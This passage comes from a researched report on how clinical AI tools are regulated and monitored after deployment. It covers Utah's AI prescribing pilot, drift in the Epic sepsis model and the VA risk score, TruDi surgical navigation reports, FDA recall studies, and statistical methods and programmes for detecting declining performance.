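Patients may also think a physician has reviewed their prescription because it carries a physician's name, even though Doctronic must tell them that they are dealing with AI. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine also involves "judgment, context, and accountability". Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not decided whether the company takes on the responsibility that a signing doctor normally bears.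 Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), at least forbids user terms that disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

Mello thinks most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot are low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one modest use leads to much larger ones. Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions within nine months. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but its first stage covers only 100 patients. Even if none of them were harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 3%. A sample this small is easier to defend for acne creams than for heart drugs.

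### Laws that require a clinician

A state can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unresolved whether the software in Nolla's pilot is a medical device that needs FDA review. The federal exclusion for decision-support software is unlikely to cover the pilot's later stages, in which no health professional checks a prescription before it goes out.

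Some other states require clinician review by law. Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates. Family doctors who use autonomous eye screening may struggle to meet this requirement, since they usually can't judge a retinal photograph. An Illinois law from August 2025 bars AI from conducting therapy and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan AI generates.

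California and Arizona have focused on health insurers. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in effect since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona passed a similar law, effective July 2026. Both laws let insurers approve care automatically, because wrongly refusing care usually harms the patient more than wrongly approving it. With prescription renewals, a wrong approval is often more harmful, but Doctronic's software would approve renewals on its own and send refusals to a physician.

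These requirements may not be permanent. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that Texas and Wyoming have relief programmes similar to Utah's, and that the company has talked to regulators in Arizona. As enacted, none of the four laws requires anyone to measure how many AI errors the reviewing clinician catches.

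## What changes in a clinical AI system after deployment?

A clinical AI system may perform differently after installation because someone has changed the software or its settings (an update), or because the patients, equipment or clinical practice around it have changed (drift). One update greatly improved a widely used sepsis model, while another made a surgical navigation system display an instrument in the wrong place. Drift is harder to find in public records because US regulators mainly collect reports of individual failures.

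### Types of change

| | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Retraining | The developer refits a sepsis model on newer records, so the same patient gets a different score |
| Update | Alert threshold | A hospital raises the score that triggers an alert, which reduces false alarms but misses more cases |
| Update | Inputs or patient group | A hospital starts using a triage tool built for general patients to manage its queue for intensive care |
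| Update | AI added to an existing device | The maker of a surgical navigation system adds software that recognises anatomy |
| Update | Local settings | A hospital silences repeat alerts about the same patient for eight hours |
| Drift | Equipment or record-keeping | A clinic replaces visits with phone calls, so a model that counts visits underestimates patients' risk |
| Drift | Patients or disease | A virus starts to cause milder illness, so fewer of the flagged patients need hospital care |
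| Drift | Feedback | Alerts prompt doctors to order the tests and drugs that researchers later count as signs of the disease |

Local settings are easy to overlook. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, prepared Epic's current sepsis model for a test. The team matched the model's inputs to the group's own data fields and trained it on about 250,000 local patient encounters. The system counted patients with no oxygen record as breathing room air. That is usually sensible, but if nurses started to record oxygen in a different field, the system would also count patients on oxygen as breathing room air, and their scores would probably fall even though nobody had changed the model.

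A model's alerts can affect the records that researchers use to judge it. Under Sepsis-3, a common definition, a patient has sepsis if the records show organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted an infection as suspected when a doctor had ordered a culture and the patient had received antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. But if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ dysfunction, it looks like a false alarm. A developer who retrains the model on these records may build either distortion into the next version.

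### How a fall in prevalence affects alerts

Suppose a hospital uses a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients a month. Prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) then falls from 10% to 4%, while the software stays the same.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 40 |
| Correct alerts (80% of those patients) | 80 | 32 |
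| Patients without the condition | 900 | 960 |
| False alerts (10% of those patients) | 90 | 96 |
| All alerts | 170 | 128 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 32/128 = 25% |

For any prevalence *p*, the positive predictive value is

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Because fewer patients are sick, only one in four alerts now identifies a real case, down from nearly one in two, and clinicians may start to ignore them. The system also misses 8 sick patients a month instead of 20. It still tells sick patients from healthy ones as well as before, so a hospital that tracked only sensitivity and specificity would see no change.

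The US Veterans Health Administration has a risk score that predicts whether a veteran will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the same formula to more than 5 million veterans in each year from 2016 to 2020. Over that period, the share of all veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among the tenth with the highest scores, the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the score wrongly flagged about 18,000 more people. Some of the agency's offices use the flagged group to track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, so that measure became less reliable too.

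The lower prevalence explains almost all of this fall. The score caught about 48% of the veterans who went on to be admitted or die, at both the start and the end. Because it always flags a tenth of veterans, it produces more false alarms when fewer of them are admitted or die. If sensitivity had stayed at its 2016 level, the positive predictive value in the last year would have been 14.4%, almost the same as the actual figure. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most, such as office visits and telehealth use, the drift did not shrink.

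They link the drift to the COVID-19 pandemic, but that is unlikely to fully explain it because about two-thirds of the fall had already appeared in outcomes measured in March 2020.

A change in the disease itself can have a larger effect. *Development and Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Derived Prediction Model* simulates how a COVID-19 risk model would have performed as the pandemic went on. From October 2020 to mid-2021, 15–22% of the infections it flagged led to hospitalisation or death. In the last six months of the data, fewer than 7% did. The model still ranked patients moderately well, but its sensitivity varied from under 30% to over 50%, so more than prevalence had changed.

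### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In the 2021 validation it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, but researchers elsewhere got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of the model. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

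Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results. One is that the model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors usually order these only once they suspect an infection. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools, not just its sepsis model, performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in the company's own.

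Epic then rebuilt the model. Version 2 uses a different kind of algorithm, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. Dutta and colleagues date its release to November 2022, about a year after the update that Epic described to Becker's Hospital Review, so the company may have released the new model in stages.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently, which allowed a direct comparison. Version 2 did better at every site. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases, version 2's positive predictive value was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for version 1. Because Epic changed the algorithm and added local tuning at the same time, the study can't show how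 much each contributed.

| Version 2 | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A score threshold of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to one of 37 at Emory, so Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold.

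Version 2 can't give a reliable score in the first hour of a patient's evaluation until a blood count is available (last row of the table), so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting these patients as missed lowers the share of sepsis cases the model caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. If a hospital's laboratory became slower, this share would fall further, even with no change to the model.

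Version 2 still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, unless the hospital silenced some of them.

Feedback could have made these results look too good, because clinicians saw the alerts. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed since the switch to version 2. This is only partly reassuring, because the old model's alerts could have influenced the earlier records in the same way.

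Dutta and colleagues avoided this feedback by hiding the scores from clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, version 2 had an AUC of 0.89 using the Sepsis-3 definition, within the range of the four live sites. Feedback therefore probably didn't inflate the live results much, although the hospitals differ in other ways.

In the same test, the model's measured performance depended on the definition of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's quality programme and 0.85 with one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. If a hospital switched definitions, its model would suddenly appear to improve or decline. The AUC also fell to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, because doctors who order one may already suspect sepsis. Performance did not drift during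 the test period, which was less than six months.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, the better model, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report. Neither study tested whether version 2 saves lives.

### The TruDi surgical navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021, after it had been on sale for about three years. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

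Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) states that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before this change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events between the change and November 2025. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. Reportedly, one patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, another had a puncture at the base of the skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

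These reports can't prove that AI made the system more dangerous. The FDA has not confirmed them, they often lack detail, and several may describe the same incident. Reuters does not give the number of operations, so readers can't calculate the rate of reports per operation. Reports rose from about three a year to about 25, but if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate would be roughly the same. Surgeons may also have become more willing to report problems.

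There is better evidence that an ordinary software change caused a location error. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), Acclarent told customers in September 2023 to stop using two models of curette, a scraping instrument, with version 2.3.1 of the software. The screen could show the tip of the curette in the wrong place, which risked damaging the patient's sight or skull base. The FDA listed the cause as "Software Design Change", and the remedy was another update, version 2.3.2. The recall notice doesn't mention AI, so the faulty change may not have involved machine learning.

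Both stroke patients have sued Acclarent in Texas. Erin Ralph had surgery in June 2022 to widen a sinus opening with a small balloon. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon and that the operation injured a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. She spent five days in intensive care, and doctors removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had a stroke after the same surgeon performed a similar operation on her in May 2023. Her lawsuit claims that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool, went ahead despite the surgeon's warning about unresolved problems, and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

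Reuters could not verify these claims, partly because a court order protects the supporting documents. The surgeon received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, which a court may consider when weighing his evidence. The 2023 recall probably doesn't settle either case, since it concerned curettes and both patients had balloon operations.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused the injuries. Both lawsuits were still under way when the article appeared. To settle the question, investigators would need to know which software version and AI features were in use, and how far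 the displayed position was from the true one.

### Recalls and adverse-event reports

A recall can remove a product from hospitals, but it often means a correction such as a software fix. Three studies have examined recalls of AI devices on the FDA's list. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked at the timing of recalls and the evidence behind each device. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared root causes. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also searched for safety notices in 18 European countries.

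| | Devices studied | Recalls | Timing | Leading causes or problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 182 recalls of 60 devices | 43% within a year of clearance | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109 recalls) |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 recalls | Not analysed | Software design (68 recalls) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices recalled | Median of 458 days after authorisation | Problems with use (12 devices), software (11) and output (10) |

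The share of recalls that came within a year was about twice that for all devices cleared through 510(k). Recalls this early suggest that many of the devices had a fault from the start, which better testing might have found. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, though this doesn't prove that the missing studies led to the recalls. Products that combine software with hardware also had a far higher recall rate than standalone software (12.1% against 2.1%), and some of those recalls may have been unrelated to AI.

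Updates seem to cause few recalls, going by the recorded causes. Chen and colleagues' table puts only 7 of the 162 recalls under software design change or software change control, although they write that software changes contribute "substantially". The true number could be higher, because companies were still investigating 37 recalls and may have recorded some faulty updates as "software design". Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions.

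Adverse-event reports are even harder to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. This doesn't mean they were the least safe, since their makers may have reported more diligently. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Two described deaths, but neither linked the death to the device.

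Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about listed AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, was labelling fetal body parts wrongly. The product's owner replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue. Another 16 reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded its device had missed only one event.

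### Why these databases miss gradual decline

US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. A gradual fall in positive predictive value from 47% to 25% may never produce a reportable event, because each false alarm looks like the ones clinicians already expected.

Many errors also can't be detected from a single patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that predicts an 80% chance of disease. One healthy patient doesn't show that the prediction was wrong. Someone has to look at many results together to detect the poor calibration, for example by finding that only 30 of 100 patients with this prediction have the disease.

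Clinicians may also stop using a poor tool without telling anyone. The reports they do file often lack the details needed to find a pattern. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and about a third had no date, so researchers could not tell whether failures clustered at one hospital or followed an update.

Recall records are also incomplete. A developer can correct a declining model through a routine update, which Lee and colleagues could count only if it was labelled as a recall. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching adverse-event report or European safety notice. The FDA has also lost some of its capacity to look for declining performance. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit were laid off or left in early 2025. Their work included checking whether the performance of devices' algorithms deteriorated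 over time.

All these studies started from the FDA's list, so they leave out software the FDA has never reviewed, including many sepsis tools. Researchers found the weaknesses of Epic's first model by comparing its scores with hospitals' patient records.

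## How are changes in performance detected, and can hospitals do it?

A hospital can detect a change in a clinical AI system's performance if it keeps the system's outputs, finds out what later happened to the patients, and sees enough cases to tell a real decline from chance variation. Large hospitals can do this for a few common conditions. A small hospital would often need years to collect enough cases alone, and the schemes that would let hospitals pool their results are mostly new or still being set up.

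### How monitoring works

A complete monitoring programme has eight steps:

1. Record each output with the software version, the inputs, the alert threshold and the time. Without the version number, nobody can tell later whether a decline began with an update.
2. Compare recent inputs with those from a reference period. Warning signs include a change in patients' average age, in the share of missing blood results, or in how often the system raises an alert. This step doesn't require knowing who was ill.
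3. Find out the true outcome from biopsies, later scans, laboratory results or a review of the notes. This has to include patients whom the system did not flag.
4. Calculate discrimination (how well the system separates sick from healthy patients, measured by sensitivity, specificity or AUC) and calibration. A quick check of calibration is to add up all the patients' predicted risks and compare the total with the number who developed the condition. If the risks add up to 100 cases and only 60 occur, the system is overestimating risk.
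5. Repeat the calculations for groups of patients, and for each scanner or ward, since a good average can hide a bad result.
6. Compare the results with a limit set in advance.
7. If a result crosses the limit, investigate. Ordinary causes come first, such as a broken data feed or a field that nurses have stopped filling in.
8. Recalibrate the system, return to the previous version, or switch it off.

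The right remedy depends on the cause. Returning to the previous version can undo a faulty update, but it won't help with drift, because the old version would face the same new patients. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks and leaves the ranking of patients alone. In its usual form, it replaces the log-odds of each prediction with

*a* + *b* × (old log-odds)

Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have a true risk of 10%. Setting *a* to −0.81 and *b* to 1 corrects this, and it also lowers a prediction of 50% to about 31%. Recalibration can't fix a system that no longer distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones.

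### Setting an alarm limit

A control chart plots a number over time and marks the range that chance alone would normally produce. The hospital in the earlier prevalence example gets 170 alerts a month from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition. The standard deviation of the monthly count is about 12, so limits three standard deviations either side of the average would be roughly 134 and 206 alerts.

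If the condition becomes rarer and affects only 40 patients a month, the expected number of alerts falls to 128, and the chart has about a 70% chance of raising an alarm in the first month, without any outcome data. If instead the condition stays as common as before but sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, the hospital gets about 150 alerts, well inside the limits, while the number of missed patients doubles from 20 to 40. Counting alerts takes little work and is worth doing, but it would usually not detect the fall in sensitivity, which is the more dangerous of these two changes.

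To track sensitivity itself, the hospital needs confirmed cases. It could run a statistical test on new data every month, but a test with a 5% false alarm rate would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in 12 months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids much of this problem by adding up small pieces of evidence.

For example, suppose the expected sensitivity is 85% and the hospital wants to know if it falls to 75%. Each confirmed case that the system missed adds four points to a running score, and each one it caught subtracts one point. The score can't go below zero, and an alarm sounds at 25. While sensitivity stays at 85%, the score tends to fall towards zero, and false alarms come about once in 950 cases. At 75%, the score tends to rise, and the alarm comes after about 75 cases on average. A hospital with ten confirmed cases a month would therefore wait between seven and eight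 months for a true alarm and get a false one about every eight years. Lowering the alarm limit would detect the fall sooner but make false alarms more frequent.

### When outcomes are late, missing or prevented

Hospitals often don't learn the true outcome in time to detect a change in performance. An emergency department can confirm a broken bone within days, but a cancer that screening missed may not appear for two years, and by then the developer may have replaced the software.

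Missing outcomes can be worse than late ones. If only flagged patients have a biopsy, the hospital can work out what share of alerts were correct, but not how many sick patients the system missed. It could investigate a random sample of unflagged patients, though a small sample gives a very rough answer. In the first example, 830 patients a month get no alert and 20 of them have the condition. If staff check 83 of the 830, they will find about two cases. This suggests 20 missed cases among all 830, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 70, so the estimated sensitivity would range from 53% to 98%.

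Successful treatment can also make a correct alert look false. Suppose the system correctly flags 80 of the 100 patients who would otherwise deteriorate, and early treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 80. The records will show 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 of whom had an alert. Measured sensitivity is then 67% instead of 80%, and the share of alerts that look correct is 24% instead of 47%. That share would be almost the same (25%) if the condition had become rarer, as in the earlier example. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a system that was preventing harm.

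Hospitals can work around this in three ways, each with drawbacks. They can measure performance during a silent period, when clinicians can't see the scores, as Mass General Brigham did with the Epic sepsis model. But a silent period before launch doesn't show how the model performs two years later. Withholding a small random share of alerts would give a continuous comparison, but some patients would go without a warning that might have helped them. Hospitals can also have clinicians who haven't seen the alert review the notes and judge whether the patient was already deteriorating. This is slower, and clinicians will disagree about some cases.

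### How many cases are enough?

The number of confirmed cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is approximately

*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

The two constants correspond to a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The table applies the formula to a system whose expected sensitivity is 85%.

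| Sensitivity falls to | Confirmed cases needed | One hospital, 10 cases a month | Ten hospitals, 100 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25 | 2.5 months | About a week |
| 75% | 91 | 9 months | Under a month |
| 80% | 342 | Nearly 3 years | 3.5 months |

If 4% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs to know the outcome for about 2,275 patients to find 91 cases. Detecting a change in a subgroup takes even longer. For a group that makes up a fifth of the cases, one hospital would need almost four years to detect a fall to 75%.

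Pooling data solves this only if the hospitals are similar and the change affects all of them, as a faulty update might. Suppose sensitivity falls to 75% at one hospital because it bought a new scanner. The average across all ten drops from 85% to 84%, and detecting a change that small would take about 8,000 cases, or nearly seven years of pooled data. The affected hospital could find the problem from its own data in nine months. A shared registry should therefore report each hospital's results as well as the total, although this will produce more false alarms.

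### Tests on hospital data

Sudden changes are the easiest to notice. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, after the pandemic brought a surge of false alerts. At 24 US hospitals, the share of patients who triggered the model's alerts each day rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of COVID-19, according to a 2021 study in *JAMA Network Open*. This rise was visible without outcome data, but the alert counts could not show how many of the extra alerts were wrong, because many patients with COVID-19 were seriously ill.

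Slow changes are harder to see and can affect one measure but not another. Davis and colleagues reported in 2017 on seven models that predicted kidney injury in patients at US veterans' hospitals, tested over nine years. All seven continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that tracked only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed the overestimation.

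Inputs can also change while performance stays the same. In 2024, Kore and colleagues tested drift detectors on more than 200,000 chest X-rays, using the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. They concluded that measuring a model's performance is a poor way to detect changes in its inputs, and that the detectors' success depended heavily on sample size. An alert that inputs have changed is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself justify switching the system off.

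Some researchers have also tested what to do after an alarm. Subasri and colleagues (2025) used records from about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate a model that predicts death. They detected harmful shifts without outcome data, and retraining the model when a shift appeared improved its performance during the pandemic. This is encouraging, but a simulation using old records doesn't show that a hospital could retrain a live model safely. Retraining doesn't always work, and it didn't for the veterans' risk score.

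The performance of commercial products can also decline. A presentation published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes a locally built tool that continuously measured how well a commercial product detected bleeding in the brain. Performance dropped rapidly after the product's use expanded to other hospitals. The cause was still under investigation and could have been the patients, the scanners or the way staff recorded diagnoses. Even so, the local team had detected a drop in performance, which most adverse-event reports have not shown.

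Two public programmes aim to automate more of this work. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* describes PRECISE-AI, a US federal research programme on tools that monitor clinical AI and keep it performing well. The FDA's page *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes the agency's own research on changes in inputs, the performance of outputs and the causes of a decline. Finding the cause is probably the hardest of these to automate, because it may be something the software doesn't record, such as a change in nurses' routine.

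AI-drafted reports are also hard to monitor because a single report can be wrong in many ways at once. The FDA has awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a method in which several language models act as a jury on AI-written radiology reports. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, reports that the project will cover a million examinations. This could make it practical to monitor products that no human team could check at that scale. However, a jury of similar models may miss the same errors, so people would still have to check a sample of its verdicts.

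### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers to test products and the rules for them. The first pilot included a monitoring service from the company Newton's Tree. The service is federated, meaning patient data stays at each hospital and only the results of the analysis are shared.

This approach suits the sample-size problem because hospitals can combine their numbers without handing over records. They still have to define cases in the same way, since the number of sepsis cases, for example, depends heavily on the definition. The pilot can help the regulator write workable rules, but it involved only a handful of products, too few to establish how many real declines in performance the service would detect.

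### Imaging registries and accreditation

Changes in AI performance are easier to detect in radiology than in most other specialties, because a radiologist usually writes a report on each scan. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry, Assess-AI, that collects AI outputs and compares them with these reports. The reports provide a quick and cheap reference for thousands of scans.

But the report isn't an independent check if the radiologist saw the AI output before writing it. When a missing mark leads the radiologist to overlook a tumour, the report matches the AI output and the case is recorded as a success in the registry. Agreement could even rise as clinicians rely more on the software. A registry could correct for some of this by adding biopsy results and later scans, or blind second readings of a small sample.

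The ACR also wants to check how hospitals manage their systems. On 1 December 2026 it launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI, which Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) calls the first of its kind. Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that it will assess how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027. No one will know whether accredited departments catch more errors until someone compares them with unaccredited ones.

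### ECRI's contract with the FDA

The FDA has started to build a national scheme for evaluating AI devices in real use. On 18 November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US non-profit ECRI, announced that the agency had given ECRI a contract to help develop it. ECRI has tested medical devices for decades and is now looking for hospitals to help build the scheme, which should measure a device's performance over time where clinicians use it. Schabacker did not give the contract's value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December.

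Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that hospitals will form an advisory group, with recruitment open until March 2027. Yesil also reports that ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. If this timeline is right, useful results are unlikely before 2028. Yesil describes the scheme as infrastructure rather than enforcement.

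The hospitals that volunteer will probably have good data and interested staff, so their results may look better than those of ordinary hospitals. This could mislead buyers who use the dashboards to judge what results to expect. Public results for each software version would still be a large improvement on the current adverse-event reports.

### ECRI's problem-reporting network

ECRI has also opened its problem-reporting network to reports about AI. The network dates from 1972 and is free and confidential. A hospital or clinician can report a wrong output, an unsafe action or a near miss, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI says its clinical and engineering staff investigate every report, tell the sender what they found, and issue hazard reports to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when they identify a safety risk.

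The network accepts reports on any AI tool used in care, including those that the FDA doesn't treat as devices. This matters because note-writing assistants were the tools that people had encountered most often in ECRI's own survey. It had 124 respondents, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance:

| In the past year, did you encounter an AI output that you believed was wrong or misleading? | Share |
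|---|---|
| Yes | 31% |
| No | 34% |
| Unsure | 35% |

Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is small, and people who have seen a problem may be more likely to answer such a survey, so these figures can't be used as error rates. More than a third were unsure whether they had seen an error, which may be the most informative result because their job is largely to know about errors.

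A reporting network can discover a fault that nobody thought to measure, such as a note assistant that swaps left and right. Like the FDA's adverse-event reports, it will mostly miss gradual decline in performance. Registries are better at detecting gradual decline but worse at finding unanticipated faults, so the two ECRI projects complement each other.

### Who can take a system offline?

Detecting a decline protects patients only if someone has the authority to act on it. Schabacker told the conference that hospitals should settle who has this authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management divides it into three decisions: whether to override an output immediately, whether to suspend the tool across a unit, and whether it is safe to restart. A hospital can write down who makes each decision, then test the arrangement with drills and incident reviews.

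The decision to restart a system is easy to neglect. Staff who lose their alerts will want them back, and the developer may send a fix within hours, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to restart. The sample-size table suggests that a single hospital can't confirm within a few days that sensitivity has recovered. It would have to rely on rerunning stored cases, including the ones that went wrong, and on results from other hospitals.

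Schabacker also wants hospitals to define what a clinician who reviews the outputs should check, and to audit whether the check works. He advises buyers to ask who was in the data used to develop and test the device, find other hospitals that use it with similar patients and staff, and seek an independent assessment where possible. The answers also give the hospital an expected level of performance, which it needs for comparison with its own results.

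### What guidance and law ask of hospitals

In the United States, the main guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. In their voluntary September 2025 guidance, they ask hospitals to set up governance for AI, test tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality after deployment and report safety events confidentially. They recommend more intensive monitoring for tools closer to decisions about patients. Hospitals choose the measures and alarm limits themselves, which gives a small hospital flexibility but little help.

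France goes into more detail. The health assessment agency HAS and the data protection authority CNIL prepared a guide for hospitals and clinicians, Renner, Valois and colleagues (2026), in *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins*. The February 2026 working draft recommends that every institution start with an inventory of its AI systems, and update it at least once a year. For each system, the inventory should include:

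- the name, version and supplier
- the purpose, the regulatory status and the departments that use it
- a named local contact
- how much patient care depends on it
- how the hospital monitors it, including indicators and incidents

An annual inventory would not keep the version number current, because a developer might release several versions in a year. The hospital would also need to log each change on the day it happens.

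The draft's advice depends on the size of the institution. Large hospitals can set up a committee, including clinicians, engineers, lawyers and patient representatives, to monitor each system's performance. A medium-sized hospital might appoint one person to coordinate the work, and a doctor in private practice has to do it personally. Renner and colleagues also recommend that hospital groups share committees, tools and expertise to support their least well-equipped members. Each system should have a person responsible for it and a procedure for staff to report when they believe it is harming the quality of care. The hospital can publish an internal summary each year of these reports and how it responded.

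HAS also has some influence over whether hospitals follow this advice. It added two criteria on AI to the certification cycle that began in September 2025, and the draft guide is meant to help hospitals meet them. The guide also states that a CE mark does not release a hospital from monitoring the system locally.

The EU's AI Act divides monitoring between the developer and the hospital. Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to have a post-market monitoring plan, and to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. Some of the data can come from hospitals. Medical device makers already have to monitor their products under device law, and the Act lets them add the new elements to their existing plan. Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, check that the input data they control is relevant and representative,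 and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

For medical devices, the delay to August 2028 also covers these duties. The French draft, written before the delay, lists the hospital duties among existing legal obligations. Even once the duties apply, a hospital that follows instructions to "monitor performance regularly" will have complied, whether or not it sees enough cases to notice a decline. Developers could make the duty meaningful by specifying the outcome to collect, the number of cases and the alarm limit, and by stating when a hospital is too small to detect a decline by itself.

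### How many hospitals evaluate their systems?

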